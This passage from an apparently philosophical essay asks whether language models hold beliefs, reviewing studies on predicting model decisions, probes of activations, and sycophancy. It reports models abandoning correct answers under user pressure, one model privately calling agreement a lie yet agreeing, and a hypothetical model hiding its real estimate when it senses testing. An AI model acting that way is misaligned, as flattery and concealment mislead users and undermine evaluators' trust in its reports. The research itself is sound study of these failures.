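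Lederman and Mahowald allow that a model can have beliefs and still make some mistakes. A model might add, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Developers call this a hallucination, but it can still help an interpreter predict the model's answers, because the model will probably go on to say that Lu has an office in Cambridge. If it next said that Lu worked in Tokyo, and then that Lu was a plumber, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would soon stop helping anyone predict its answers. If it were equally inconsistent about everything, an interpretivist would have to conclude that it had no beliefs.

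An interpreter could still defend the claim that a model has a certain belief by changing the desires she attributes to it whenever a prediction fails. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model whose answers vary may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may be saying things it doesn't believe. This could be true of some models. But if the interpreter appeals to such a goal only after a prediction fails, she can reconcile any belief with any answer, as one could with Dennett's lectern.

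Joe's excuse for denying that he had beer implied something an observer could check, and a model's excuse should too. If the model praised the poem only to please the user, it should become more critical when the user says she wants criticism, and it should change its verdict for a user who prefers a different kind of verse. An interpreter who writes down these predictions before seeing the answers can find out that she was wrong. She could also compare her predictions with those of someone who thinks the model merely repeats the most common opinion about poems of that kind. If that person predicted just as well with less effort, there would be little reason to say that the model believed anything about the poem.

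## Testing whether belief ascriptions predict what a model does

The user with the poem could test her explanation of the model's praise by writing down predictions before she saw any more answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They put 24,000 questions to each of nine language models, set some of the answers aside, and tried to predict them from the rest by assuming that the model had a certain degree of belief about each matter. If these predictions had failed, an interpretivist would have had a reason to deny that the models had beliefs about these matters.

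A good test of whether a model has a belief has to specify in advance how that belief would show up in what the model does. Predictable answers aren't enough, since an alarm clock is predictable too. In a post about the psychology of language models, Wilder argues that we also need a standard for how beliefs and actions should fit together. Without one, we could find beliefs to suit any behaviour, as with Dennett's example of the lectern.

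### One hidden number for each case

Each question had a yes-or-no answer that the model could not know for certain. There were three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, the model judged whether a patient from an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. One patient was a seventy-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. The second kind came from games of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model read what one player knew so far and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model judged whether participants in one condition of a social science experiment would score higher on average than those in the other.

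Smolin and Wilder asked about each case in sixteen ways. Three prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, either as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the other twelve told the model how cautious to be, using three different framings:

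- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Failing to screen a patient who has the disease is four times as costly as screening one who doesn't.
- A bet gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

These are equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

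They then assumed that one hidden number, z, underlies all sixteen answers about a case. It ranges from 0 to 1 and represents the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The answers are evidence about z. For example, a model that takes the bet at four to one and declines it at two to one probably has a z between 0.20 and 0.33.

For each model and each kind of case, they used about four-fifths of the cases to learn how the answers to each prompt depend on z. In the remaining cases, they estimated z from only the three reports of probability and predicted the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from only the decisions and predicted the reports. They assumed that the answers are related only through z, so if an observer already knows z, learning that the model accepted a bet doesn't help her predict whether it will recommend screening. If the answers depended on several unrelated things,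 a single number would predict them badly.

### Why the link to action has to be simple

A single number can hold a lot of information if we can read it any way we like. Suppose a model decides each of thirteen cases by tossing a coin. An observer could write the decisions as a string of 0s and 1s, put "0." in front, and call the result z. She could then recover the fifth decision by reading the fifth digit after the decimal point. The number z would reproduce every decision, but it would not be a degree of belief.

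Setting some answers aside defeats this trick, because an observer can't read a digit she hasn't seen, but it doesn't defeat every trick. A model might accept a bet on kidney disease only when it has called the disease either very likely or very unlikely. With a flexible enough link between z and betting, an observer could learn this pattern and predict the bets perfectly. But the model would be betting on the disease in cases where it had just called it very unlikely, so its bets would not express a belief that the patient was ill.

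Smolin and Wilder therefore required the link to be monotone, so that a higher z always makes the model more likely to screen the patient or take the bet. Their main formula for a decision is

logit Pr(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit z, with βⱼ > 0.

Here logit z is the natural logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z), and each prompt j has only two adjustable numbers. They also required the model's stated probabilities to average z, so that z is on the same scale as a probability.

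The monotone link comes from an earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which also restricts the desires that an interpreter may ascribe to a model. These desires can depend on the action and on whether the patient is in fact ill, but not on the rest of the patient's description. Without this rule, we could ascribe to the model a desire to do, for each patient, exactly what it did. That would fit any behaviour, and we wouldn't need to mention what the model believed about the patients' kidneys.

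For the twelve decisions with a stated or implied threshold, Smolin and Wilder also tried a stricter formula. It uses the same α and β for all three framings and takes the threshold τ from the prompt:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ].

When α is 0, this is the same as

odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of τ)^β.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's z for a certain patient is 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, and that β is 4.

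| Threshold τ | Odds of τ | Odds of z ÷ odds of τ | Odds of acting | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 1 to 4 | 1.33 | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 3 | 81 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 6.33 | 1,609 | over 0.99 |

A model that applied its instructions perfectly would never act at the first threshold and always act at the other three. A β of 4 allows for some mistakes, mostly when z is close to the threshold. If β were 1, the chances of acting would be 0.40, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.86, so the model's belief would affect its actions much less. A negative α would make the model less likely to act at every threshold. Once we have estimated α and β from other cases, saying that the model gives this patient a 25 per cent chance of disease commits us to all the figures in the last column, for bets and costs as well as for stated thresholds.

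### How good the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly by concordance. They took pairs of cases in which the model's actual answers differed and counted how often the predictions ranked the two cases correctly. For example, if a model screened one patient and not another, the prediction was right if it gave the first patient a higher chance of screening. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

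The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Small models scored much lower, and the results improved roughly in line with general ability. Weaker models became only somewhat more likely to act as z rose, while the strongest nearly always acted once z passed a certain point.

One number per case had predicted the answers well, but a more complex description might have done better. Smolin and Wilder therefore tried giving each case two hidden numbers and, separately, allowing the link to bend while keeping it monotone. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. This is some evidence that the answers about each patient reflected one estimate rather than a mixture of several tendencies. One number can also stand in for sixteen answers with little loss, which is the kind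 of saving Dennett's compression test is meant to detect.

Another rival method would ignore belief and predict a model's decisions from the patient's age and medical history. This might work well for kidney patients, but nothing learned from them would help predict decisions in a game of Werewolf. The stricter formula did carry over. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with domains, and finally changed both framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, the concordance was close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Weaker models did considerably worse on these tests than on the original ones. This is the experiment's best evidence for ascribing beliefs, because the only thing the kidney and Werewolf tasks share is how a degree of belief should affect a decision.

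An observer usually doesn't have sixteen answers to work with, so asking the model directly would be more convenient. For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success that all the other answers gave together. For weak models, it gave much less.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that something has beliefs. A short program could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, state it as a probability, and compare it with the threshold in each prompt. It would do almost perfectly on the kidney cases. An interpretivist can deny that the program has beliefs, as she would with a thermostat, because its answers are easy to predict from its design. She can't use that reason to dismiss a language model that passes the same test on game transcripts and descriptions of experiments.

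The test is also narrow. Each decision was a single choice about a yes-or-no question, and the model never had to carry out a plan or deal with the consequences. No user argued with it or came back the next day, so the experiment can't show whether its beliefs would stay stable under pressure over time, as Schwitzgebel's fifth condition for belief\* requires. Most of the decision prompts also told the model what to aim for. This made the belief easier to isolate but avoided the problem of the praised poem, in which an interpreter has to work out what the model believes and what it wants at the same time.

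The beliefs tested were also new. The models had to give their reasoning before each answer, so they may have worked out a similar estimate from the patient's details every time. People also form opinions about strangers on the spot, and a steady tendency to reach the same estimate is a disposition. But a model could pass this test without having a settled view about the element two places to the right of manganese.

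### When words and choices disagree

Other researchers have found language models less consistent than this. Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues (2025), who tested whether models bet in the direction their stated beliefs implied, and argued that models' actions don't match those beliefs. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who argued that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

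A model's bets can depend on how likely it takes an event to be even when they look inconsistent with the probability it gives. Suppose a model puts an event at 60 per cent and then refuses a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, but the model may need a probability of 70 per cent before it will take such a bet. It would then refuse at 60 per cent and accept at 80. Smolin and Wilder found patterns of this kind in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet than when it described the same choice in terms of costs. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that a weaker model can have degrees of belief even if it doesn't hold them as probabilities that it can apply to any decision.

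This is a fair reply, because a person who refuses a good bet may simply dislike gambling. But it would be too easy to make if we could choose a new threshold for every prompt, as Smolin and Wilder's main formula allows. Their stricter formula doesn't allow this, and the weaker models do worse on it because they are inconsistent. An observer can still predict these models, but she has to learn separately how they treat each kind of question.

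Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent probability of heart disease, and diagnoses it in forty of them. If 30 per cent reflects all the information the model has about their risk, the forty should be no more likely to have the disease than the other sixty. If the disease is much more common among the forty, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

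They found some mismatch of this kind in all sixteen combinations of four models and four medical tasks. To see how much it mattered, they tried to predict who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, and by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. So the stated probability was a good but incomplete summary for the stronger model. The models' choices also generally moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, with a clear violation in only one of the sixteen combinations.

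Another of their tests checked whether the models' estimates obeyed the rules of probability. If 30 per cent of patients like this one smoke, and a model puts the risk of disease at 40 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for the rest, its overall estimate should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. The models' overall estimates were often some way off, and models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. These errors would count against ascribing beliefs to the models if interpretivism required perfect rationality, but people break the same rules, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Predicting what a model will do depends more on whether its decisions follow its estimate than on whether all its estimates are consistent with each other.

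Yamin and colleagues proved that their two conditions on decisions are the most that anyone can test from stated probabilities and choices in a single task without making assumptions about the model's preferences. They also point out that passing shows only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent with the stated belief, and a sufficiently sophisticated liar could do the same.

### Reasons that models give for their choices

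A model can also be wrong about why it chose something. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked small language models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all four. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

Freedman and Toni used 400 problems of each kind to estimate how much weight each attribute had in a model's choices, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are equal on the other two attributes. Efficacy counts 1.5 in favour of A and safety counts 2 in favour of B, so the prediction is B, with safety as the main reason even though efficacy has the greater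 weight.

Their predictions matched the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time. The attribute a model named matched the one the weights picked out only 61.0 per cent of the time, though this is well above the 25 per cent expected from naming one of the four at random. Some mismatches arose because two attributes mattered almost equally. Models disagreed with the weights in 42 per cent of the closest cases and in only 11 per cent of the clearest. The models were also selective about which attributes they named. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models hardly ever named the symmetry.

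The weights are only an estimate, so in a mismatch the model might have been right about its own reasons. Freedman and Toni therefore tested 314 mismatches by removing one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute that the weights had picked out changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute that the model had named.

Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism, and claim only a weak form of it, limited to decisions like these. They measured something closer to a set of priorities than to a belief about how the world is, and Moore and Botterill would presumably call it an attitude. But models also have dispositions to say what matters most to them, and these are part of the profile for believing that safety matters most. A model that regularly chose the safer drug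 but named efficacy as its reason would fit only part of that profile, rather like Juliet. The models were also small, and their results varied widely. For choices between policies, GPT-5-mini with extra reasoning named the predicted attribute 85 per cent of the time, while for software GPT-5-nano without extra reasoning did so only 37 per cent of the time.

### What researchers can measure inside a model

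All these experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. A common tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of these numbers but not the text. Researchers train the probe on activations from sentences they know to be true or false, then test whether it can classify new sentences. If it can, the model's activations carry information that distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

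That is not yet a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an inner representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know, such as that Paris is in France.
- Coherence: it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and treats the denial of either in the opposite way.
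- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for cities, numbers and plants.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its answers. If researchers alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they look like those for a falsehood, a model that would have recommended an umbrella should now recommend something worse.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" very well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes hadn't been detecting truth. Even a probe that handles "not" might be detecting whether most Westerners believe a sentence, because the sentences researchers can safely label are mostly ones that everybody accepts.

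Herrmann and Levinstein grant that on many accounts a believer needs no inner representation of truth, and that the uniformity condition goes against the spirit of those accounts. They still examine a model's internals, for two practical reasons. Paying a person for accurate forecasts can reveal what she believes, but a language model can't spend money, and in 2024 they thought its behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. The second reason is weaker now that coding agents carry out long plans, and Smolin and Wilder's predictions succeeded although nobody paid the models.

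In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four conditions to several models. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their activations in the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that were consistent across subjects, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein had reported weak evidence against uniformity. The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief.

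Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can support this kind of conclusion. Their main objection concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it. A builder preparing a quote may assume that timber prices will rise, even though she doesn't believe it, to protect herself from a loss. While she works on the quote, the assumption guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions. A representation in a model could likewise meet all four conditions even if the model only accepts its content and doesn't believe it.

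Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes. The builder will drop her assumption if the client agrees to pay for any increase, even though she has learned nothing new about timber. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe a model in many settings, with different prompts, tools and earlier conversation. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the feature in question.

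Their objection also shows a gap in the behavioural experiments. A model that screens more patients when missing a case is worse may have a fixed degree of belief and a lower threshold, or it may assume that patients are ill when the stakes are high. Either would lead to the same decisions. A better test would be to tell the model that missing a case is nineteen times as bad and then ask for the probability. If the figure rose, the model's attitude would look more like acceptance. Yamin and colleagues did something close to this when they asked for probabilities again after telling the models how their forecasts would be scored. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1, the answers changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated, while Llama's changed considerably more.

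Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's reading needs interpretation, but this doesn't make probes useless. They borrow an example from neuroscience that shows how behavioural and internal evidence can work together. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing weak electric fields. Scientists had studied the brains of these fish using signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey affects only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Observing the behaviour helped them find the mechanism, which then helped explain the behaviour.

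### Using inner evidence to predict untested behaviour

A dispositionalist or an interpretivist can use a model's activations to predict how it would behave in untested situations, because inner workings can be evidence about dispositions without being part of belief.

Suppose two models both put a patient's risk at 30 per cent in all sixteen prompts and make every decision accordingly. The first has calculated a risk of 30 per cent, while the second has calculated 70 per cent but gives lower figures whenever the text suggests that someone is testing it. If a probe that has been reliable elsewhere gives 30 per cent for the first model and 70 per cent for the second, we have reason to expect them to behave differently with a real patient. On a dispositional account, this difference in what they would do makes it wrong to say that both believe the risk is 30 per cent.

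Some made-up figures show how strong such evidence could be. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is hiding its real estimate. She has a probe that raises an alarm for 80 per cent of models that do this and for 5 per cent of models that don't. If the alarm goes off, the chance that this model is hiding its estimate rises to

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

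Researchers have good reason to test a model in situations where it has no sign that anyone is watching. If one method of reading the model's activations works for claims about cities, numbers and plants, they also have some reason to trust it on a subject where they don't know the answer and haven't yet observed what the model does. If changing one inner state (steering) alters the model's stated probability, its bets and its advice together, we can expect that state to affect related behaviour that nobody has tested.

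To measure the figures of 80 and 5 per cent, however, the tester would need models that she already knew to be hiding their estimates, and she could know this only from how they behaved in other circumstances or how they had been trained. So Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour has to come first. If the probe kept flagging a model that treated the risk as 30 per cent in every new situation, even when it had little to gain by doing so, a dispositionalist should eventually conclude that the probe was wrong about that model.

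## What to say when dispositions are unstable

It is harder to judge what a model believes by its behaviour when that behaviour is unstable, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was when it answered the question about manganese. Other models give the same answer until a user objects. Dispositionalists and interpretivists have to say which changes of answer count against a belief, since believers should sometimes change their minds too.

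### Five ways an answer can change

Suppose a model says that iron is two places to the right of manganese, and on another occasion says that cobalt is. At least five things could explain the difference:

- Random variation: the text was exactly the same both times, but the sampling program drew different tokens.
- Sensitivity to wording: the user asked the same question in different words.
- Giving way to pressure: the user insisted that the answer was cobalt, but gave no reason to think so.
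- Drift: nobody disputed the answer, but a long conversation had built up in the context window.
- Revision: the user pasted in a periodic table, which shows cobalt in that place.

A believer's dispositions should change only through revision, in response to new evidence. Schwitzgebel's fifth condition for belief\* requires this stability, so a model fails the condition if its dispositions change merely because the user is annoyed or the conversation is long.

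It can be hard to tell whether a model has revised its answer because of evidence or given way to pressure. A user's opinion on a chemistry question is some evidence if she teaches chemistry, and "Are you sure?" gives the model good reason to check its working even though it contains no evidence. A correct new answer doesn't show that the model responded to evidence, because a model that agrees with everyone will sometimes agree with someone who is right. The "Evidence-Driven Revision" track of *BeliefShift* (2026), a set of tests, examines whether models can separate revision based on evidence from changes caused by conversational pressure.

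### Repeated questions and reworded questions

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured random variation by asking models for a verdict on each of 240 short moral stories 21 times. Even the three models that later proved most responsive to users' opinions gave the same verdict all 21 times on 175 to 223 of the stories. Identical verdicts don't guarantee that a model would never answer differently, since a model that gave the other verdict on a story 13 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of giving the same verdict all 21 times.

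Changes to a prompt's wording or format have caused larger problems. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), fifteen models judged the ordinary meaning of words for legal purposes, and their judgments often changed when researchers rephrased the question.

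The studies reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) find that larger models are generally less sensitive to wording, but that none is immune. When *Brittlebench* (2026) altered individual words or added context, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models with public weights. However, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with careful paraphrases and found no reliable change in how four models chose.

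When a model's answers vary with the wording of a question, the variation doesn't always count equally against its having a belief. If a model knows the answer but garbles it in an unfamiliar format, the format may only be masking its belief. But if it affirms under one wording that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and under another that iron is, it lacks an important part of the profile for believing either.

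### When a user objects

In AI research, "sycophancy" is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Huang and Zhang measured one form of it in eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already given its verdict on a story, added a single line from the user, and asked for the verdict again. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, while others only questioned the verdict. They also ran the replay without an added line, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. The table shows the extra changes of verdict, in percentage points, for four of the models.

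| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily an opinion sways a model barely predicts how easily a question does. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the two was −0.01. A single sycophancy score would therefore hide which kind of pressure sways a model, which is what an interpreter most needs to know.

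The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When the user raised no objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15 per cent of its replies. Under four of the six polite objections, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. It behaved like someone who checks her sums when a friend looks doubtful, which is close to revision even though the friend has given no evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 simply gave way. It mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

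Two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, also seem to have given in to pressure. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pressure led them to abandon a right answer 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of the time, but to switch from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of the time. Part of this gap is expected, because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Still, if the objections had mainly prompted the models to think again, the models should have abandoned fewer right answers.

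Real users may object more than once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a user who was sure of a false claim and kept arguing for it in conversations of up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. They counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model collapsed.

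| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 per cent of a sample of its verdicts. Random variation doesn't explain the collapses. DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 91 to 93 per cent of the false facts by turn 25 at all four temperature settings Tang and colleagues tried.

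These rates depend on the user as well as the model. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 20 per cent of the false facts when the user followed a fixed script of four objections, and on 50 per cent when the simulated user adapted to its replies. Wording also matters. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared twelve new ways of applying pressure with a standard script on three small models. On average, the new wordings lowered the collapse rate by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the rates for individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard script's rate to 8 points above it.

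Newer models don't consistently do better. Claude Sonnet 5 gives way to a contrary opinion much more than Sonnet 4.6 did, but to a mild question much less. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdicts on the moral stories under either kind of pressure. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averages 1.60 and Opus 5 averages 1.77 on a sycophancy audit that Anthropic designed and ran itself. The scale runs from 1 to 10 and lower is better, so the improvement is small.

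### Whether models hold on to anything

People give up some beliefs easily, such as that a friend still lives in Germany, and strongly resist giving up others. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) examines whether language models have any of the second kind. It defines a core belief as one that many others depend on, so that giving it up would force changes to them. Someone can be certain of a trivial fact that nothing else depends on, so certainty alone doesn't make a belief core.

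They chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which they regard as the least central of the five. They then tried to talk each model out of each proposition without offering evidence against it. They appealed to friendship and trust, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

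The researchers tested eight models in autumn 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and two from DeepSeek. All of them gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 they tested eight successors: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and two newer DeepSeek models. Several of these resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but the researchers eventually got every model to give way.

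It is unclear how firmly the newer models resisted. According to a supplement to the first version of the paper, GPT-5.2 held out on all five propositions, in all 65 turns, while GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. But when Sokol and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly, it suspended judgment about the Moon landings after extended pressure. The revised paper says that every model eventually gave way. It also says that each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave way, but its chart covers all twenty turns regardless of the model's answers, which makes it hard to compare how long different models lasted.

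Sokol and her co-authors ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any of them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a commitment is unshakeable, but it doesn't show how often a model gives way. The original abstract of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition". The revised version claims only that, under the test conditions, these five propositions lacked the protection expected of core beliefs.

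How the models gave in is more revealing than the fact that they did. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model kept its commitment at the crucial moment while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. People often keep a belief in this situation. Someone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that a runner never reaches the finishing line still believes that runners finish races. A model that gives up arithmetic because it has lost a debate about the nature of knowledge is treating arithmetic as just another debatable claim.

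These models may still have had beliefs about Madrid. Core beliefs are a special class, and a person can believe something that a persistent stranger could talk her out of. A false statement also doesn't always show that a model has lost a belief. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a world where the sun circles overhead like a lamp, but Sokol and her co-authors allow that a model could write this while only supposing that the Earth is flat. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false, then took this back on its own when the user demanded that it repeat the claim without qualification.

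### Drift and revision over a long conversation

A model's answers can change even when nobody is trying to change them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's stated views on political issues shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read texts from the opposing side. In tasks where each choice of tool corresponded to a belief, the models' choices shifted in line with their statements.

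That last result makes it harder to dismiss the changes as mere talk. However, Grok 4's shift may be a reasonable response to arguments rather than drift. Someone who reads good arguments for the other side should change her view somewhat, and the shift alone doesn't show whether she changed it because of the arguments or because she had heard one side a lot. One way to find out would be to give a model equally long texts containing good and bad arguments and check whether the good ones change its answers more, as they should if it is a believer.

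In *Drift No More?* (2025), models drifted from their original goals during rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, but the drift levelled off, and reminding them of the goal reduced it. This drift was in how well the models kept to a task, so it doesn't show that drift in opinions also levels off.

### Seventy answers in a hundred

Suppose an observer opens 100 new conversations with a model and asks in each whether cobalt is two places to the right of manganese. The model answers yes in 70 and no in 30. This sample is compatible with a long-run rate of yes answers from about 60 to 78 per cent. Even if the observer knew the exact rate, she would still need to know when the thirty denials occur and what accompanies them.

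The model's answers may follow no pattern. After saying yes, it may be equally likely to give cobalt's atomic number as 26 or 27, and its answer may make no difference to anything else it writes. In that case, it has no belief about P on any of these accounts. Thirty denials are also too many for belief\*, which requires that a model rarely deny P. A dispositionalist would say that a person who guessed afresh every time had no belief about P either.

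A different pattern would make this an in-between belief. Suppose the model always gets P right when it lists the elements in order, but usually denies P when it has to answer immediately. Suppose also that it draws the right conclusions from P in a chemistry exercise but not in a quiz. It would then fit one definite part of the profile but not another, much as Juliet did, and "it kind of believes P" would be the best short answer.

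The denials might instead come from a masked belief. Perhaps all thirty occurred when the user had just said she was sure it was iron. Tang and colleagues found some evidence of masking in the reasoning that models write before a reply. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed, although in its reasoning it had called agreement a lie and planned a correction that it then left out of the reply. When models gave in to false claims, their reasoning still contained the correct position 83 per cent of the time for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 50 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 5. The Gemini and Claude figures cover only the cases where the model produced such reasoning, which it did not do on every turn.

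Tang and colleagues infer that the models chose to please the user. This may be right, but a fact can appear in a model's reasoning without the model believing it, just as someone can write down an opinion she is still considering. If the belief is only masked, it should show up again when the pressure stops. The model should return to cobalt when the user says she doesn't mind being wrong, and should use 27 as the atomic number if she asks it to write a program. A disposition also can't be masked too often. Joe's stinginess hides his belief about the beer when he has a guest, but most of the time he doesn't have one. If a model is nearly always replying to users who have opinions, giving way to them may be its normal condition.

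Another possibility is fragmentation, the idea that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum applied to people like Juliet. Suppose the model answers yes whenever the conversation is about chemistry and no whenever it is about jewellery, and its other answers and choices in each context are consistent with that answer. A representationalist would explain this by saying that the model has separate stores of beliefs. A dispositionalist can say that the model believes P in one context and denies it in the other, without taking a view on how it stores either belief.

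Fragmentation is too easy to claim if the observer can choose the contexts afterwards. She could put each of the 100 conversations in its own context and report 100 steady beliefs, but this list would be no shorter than the list of answers. She has to specify a few contexts in advance and predict new answers from them. The beliefs must also last for a while within each context, which they may not do. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a game of twenty questions in which models had to choose a target secretly and answer yes or no to guesses. Their answers did not stay consistent with one target throughout the game.

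### Why a 70 per cent rate is not a credence of 0.7

A credence is a degree of belief, so one might think the model simply believes P to degree 0.7. But the rate of yes answers can change without any change in the model. If it answers with a single word, a temperature setting of T changes the odds of yes as follows:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).
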